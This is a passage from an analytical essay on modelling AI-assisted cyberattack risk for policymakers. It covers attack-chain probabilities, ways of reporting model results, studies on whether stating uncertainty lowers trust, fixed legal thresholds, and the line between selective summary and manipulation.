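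The step where AI helps attackers most is not necessarily the best place for a safeguard. Lowering one step's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the attack's overall chance of success by 11%, while lowering another's from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces it by a third. To compare safeguards, a defender needs to know the chance of success at each step and how much each safeguard would lower it.

Modellers can leave out some details without losing much accuracy. To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask how AI would affect steps whose probability was already at least 85% without it. AI could raise the probability of such a step to 100% at most, so leaving it unchanged understates the risk by no more than 15%. But these errors compound, and doing this for three steps could understate the risk by 39%.

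### Simplifying the model or its presentation

Readers' limited time is a good reason to shorten a presentation but a poor reason to simplify the model behind it. If an official asks about a detail that the presentation left out, modellers can supply it only if they included it in the model.

The modellers' own limits are a better reason to shorten the model. Helgeson and colleagues favour fast models because computing time is limited. Exploring a model's uncertainty with 10,000 runs would take one computer about a week if each run took a minute, but less than three hours if each took a second. An attack-chain model runs almost instantly, so computing time is no reason to shorten it, but experts' time may be. Murray and colleagues report that their experts needed weeks or months to complete two rounds of estimates. Murray's team considered modelling every route through one typical company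 network, but decided that the data were too sparse and that experts would have to supply too many estimates.

Modellers can also derive a simple model from a complex one, as they did with the carbon budget formula. An AI risk modeller could run a full model many times and look for a short formula that reproduces its results. Without the full model, the modeller would have to guess which details are safe to omit.

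### Four ways to report a model

A modeller who has decided what to include can still report it in several ways. The table applies four designs to the five-step attack.

| Design | What an official would receive | Decision it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model throughout | Five chances and their product | Checking many AI models against a threshold | Nobody can recover what it leaves out |
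| Full model with one headline figure | "10% of attacks would succeed" | One urgent choice with a known limit | The range and conditions disappear |
| Layered reports | The two cases, then the steps, then every estimate | Ranking safeguards | It takes time to write and keep consistent |
| Ensemble reported by what its members agree on | "All five models put the rate above 1%" | Raising an alarm | It can hide a justified minority view |

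*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is close to the first design. It uses a small multiplicative model and starts from an estimate that cyberattacks without AI do $500 billion of damage a year worldwide. It states its simplifying assumptions, such as that the chances of success on different routes of attack are independent. A regulator could repeat such a calculation for each new AI model, and a developer could check it. Setting the threshold is harder, because the regulator needs to know how much harm lies on either side of it. The full model is useful for this and for checking the small model when a result falls near the threshold.

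A headline figure from a full model can at least include the correlation that the shortcut missed. If the limit is 9% and a decision is due today, "10%" may be all an official needs. But the official cannot tell from that figure alone that it comes from two very different cases, or what would change it. The social cost of carbon was also a single figure, which made it easy for regulators to apply and for a new administration to change.

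Layered reports suit officials who have to choose between safeguards, because they keep the detail about each step. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose such a method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool then combines the estimates into a report card, so a reader can trace the summary back to the reasons for it. In the example, the correct average is slightly below 10%, in the same 1–10% band as the shortcut's result, so the report card would be the same either way. Bands make small errors harmless unless a result is near an edge, as this one is. If the detailed layers might help attackers, the modeller can share them only with trusted bodies, as participants in the modelling workshop recommended.

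Agreement among models is most useful for an alarm, when an official needs to know that a risk is serious but not exactly how large it is. If five models estimate a rate between 3% and 30%, all of them support a warning that it exceeds 1%. Officials must separately choose how many models have to agree before they raise an alarm. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, independently of the others. All five will detect it only 33% of the time, but at least three will do so 94% of the time. If each model also has a 20% chance of a false alarm, at least three will raise one 6% of the time, while all five almost never will. AI risk models that rely on the same experts are not independent, so requiring a majority of them to agree would provide less protection against both errors.

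### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Modellers may prefer a bare headline figure because they expect officials to lose trust in an uncertain one. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this concern in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In one experiment, some of the 1,122 participants read that an official report had estimated UK unemployment at 1,484,000. Some of these readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read only that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

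Across all the topics in that experiment, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the drop for the vague sentence was statistically significant. Over the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. On the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain but did not make them trust it less.

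Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and found that giving a range might slightly lower trust in a number but did not affect trust in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of these studies used invented situations with no real communicator.

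An average effect of zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% as a sign of the opposite. Prior beliefs may explain some of the difference. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. But *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the reaction depends on whether the evidence fits what a person already believes.

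The kind of uncertainty also matters. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Communicating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge, raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while communicating a lack of consensus had a negative effect of 0.12. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (de Witte) describes research on climate predictions in which Americans trusted scientists' predictions more when the scientists were specific about the uncertainty, but less when the scientists acknowledged that other, unknown factors could matter.

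These findings are less reassuring for AI risk models than for unemployment statistics, because AI experts disagree and their lists of scenarios are incomplete. Nearly all the participants were members of the public rather than officials. The width of the ranges may be less of a problem. METR's interval for one AI model's time horizon ran from 6 to 98 hours. Van der Bles and colleagues tested a range almost as wide in relative terms. They told readers that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and this did not significantly lower trust in the number. Trust did fall when they left out the central estimate or wrote the range as "±99,000".

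Stating uncertainty can reduce action even if it does not reduce trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States in which people were less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19 after reading how uncertain the benefit was. In the calculation, stating the uncertainty lowered u. This is harmful if wearing glasses works, but otherwise beneficial.

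### Trust after a wrong headline

The calculation covers a single decision, but modellers usually hope to advise on the next one too. Suppose the simple version makes a visible mistake after the first decision, and officials' use of it, u, falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while their use of the full model stays at 0.2. Over two decisions, the simple version is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 60 = 36 and the full model is worth 0.2 × 100 × 2 = 40, so the full model is now the better choice.

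Experiments confirm that people lose more trust in a source that was confident and turned out to be wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a trial in which people read a certain or an uncertain version of a government representative's announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. Both lost trust after reading conflicting information, but the trust of those who had read the certain version ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, found a similar effect among 800 people who read that a health authority had been wrong to rule out a link between a vaccine and heart inflammation. People lost less trust if the authority had acknowledged uncertainty at the start.

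McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh*, measured both sides of this trade-off with central bank forecasts. They showed members of the British public either a single line for future inflation or a fan chart, which adds shaded bands for less likely outcomes. Participants, who were paid for accuracy, made their own forecasts, saw the central bank's, learned that it had been wrong, and then saw an updated one.

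At first, people who saw the single line stayed about 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast than those who saw the fan chart. After a large error that took inflation further above the bank's longer-term forecast, the fan chart group stayed about 0.25 points closer. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy. Using slightly different figures, they estimate that its benefit after a large, damaging error is about five times its initial disadvantage. The benefit outweighs the disadvantage on average if such errors follow more than about one forecast in eight by the first set of figures, or one in five by theirs, even without counting smaller benefits after milder errors. However, once participants had seen the bank's updated forecast, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

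Another finding from the study may explain why the single line was fragile. Half of the public thought the line showed little uncertainty, although it contained no information about uncertainty. Many people apparently took a precise number to be certain, a mistake experts made much less often.

In these results, people reacted to false certainty rather than to simplicity, so a modeller can answer part of the objection to simple headlines by publishing a short result with a range. A full model will sometimes be wrong too, and its builders will lose trust if they hide its uncertainty. But AI risk modellers have few chances to earn trust back, since most of them are estimating disasters that have not happened. They can soonest check and correct estimates of ordinary cyber losses, or of how often attackers complete a single step, against real events.

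### When a simplification becomes law

Once lawmakers write a simplification into law, companies have to follow it and u rises to nearly 1. This makes simple legal measures attractive, but it also increases the damage if V turns negative. Suppose a rule is worth 60 in its first year and its value falls by 30 each year as AI changes. Over two years its total value is 60 + 30 = 90, but if lawmakers leave it in place for five, the losses of 30 and 60 in the last two years cancel all of that.

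A fixed rule may also treat different risks as equal. Suppose a law applies to any AI that gives attackers an average chance of at least 0.6 across the five steps. It would cover an AI with a 0.6 chance at every step, which attackers use successfully 7.8% of the time. It would also cover an AI with chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which has the same average but lets attackers succeed only 1.5% of the time. Developers could also game the rule by lowering the chance of success at whichever step was easiest to change.

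Lawmakers cannot always wait for a better measure, and companies need to know what a rule requires. The best response is to make the simplification easier to replace. Lawmakers can set a review date, let an agency update the definition, and fund people to keep running the full model and notice when the simplification diverges from it. An agency under pressure from the companies it regulates may still fail to update the definition.

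### When a summary becomes manipulation

A modeller who tries to raise u may start choosing true statements for their effect on officials. In the five-step example, "one attack in six could succeed" would alarm an official, and "97% of attacks could fail" would reassure one. Each statement describes only one of the two cases. Officials are vulnerable to this kind of selection. In the experiment with US local government employees, the employees preferred programmes whose effects were shown as percentage changes.

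Under the use-times-value calculation, a misleading summary that raises u does good if V is positive, but the modeller's estimate of V may be wrong. Officials often know things that modellers do not, such as how much a restriction would harm the hospitals and companies that rely on an AI model for their own defence. An official who has received only one of the two cases cannot use that knowledge to correct the modeller's mistake. Deception also damages trust if officials discover it, which lowers u for honest advice later.

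Every summary is selective, and a modeller who refuses to select leaves the choice to newspapers and lobbyists. This justifies selecting what matters for the decision, but not what supports a particular answer. Modellers can check which they have done by asking whether they would have reported the same quantities if the results had pointed the other way. It is easier to prove that they would have if they decided on the format before running the model.

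Openness also seems to damage trust less than modellers might fear. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) rewrote persuasive messages to give both risks and benefits, disclose the quality of the evidence and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. They found that this did not undermine trust. If the persuasive version does produce more action, the modeller has to choose between influence and honesty, and cannot settle that choice from the size of u alone.

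Uncertain advice can still lead to a firm decision. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* describes a patient who learns that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of relieving chronic pain, and is quite certain of wanting it. Similarly, an official whose risk limit is 1% can act on an estimate of "3% or 17%" without knowing which figure is right, because both are above the limit.
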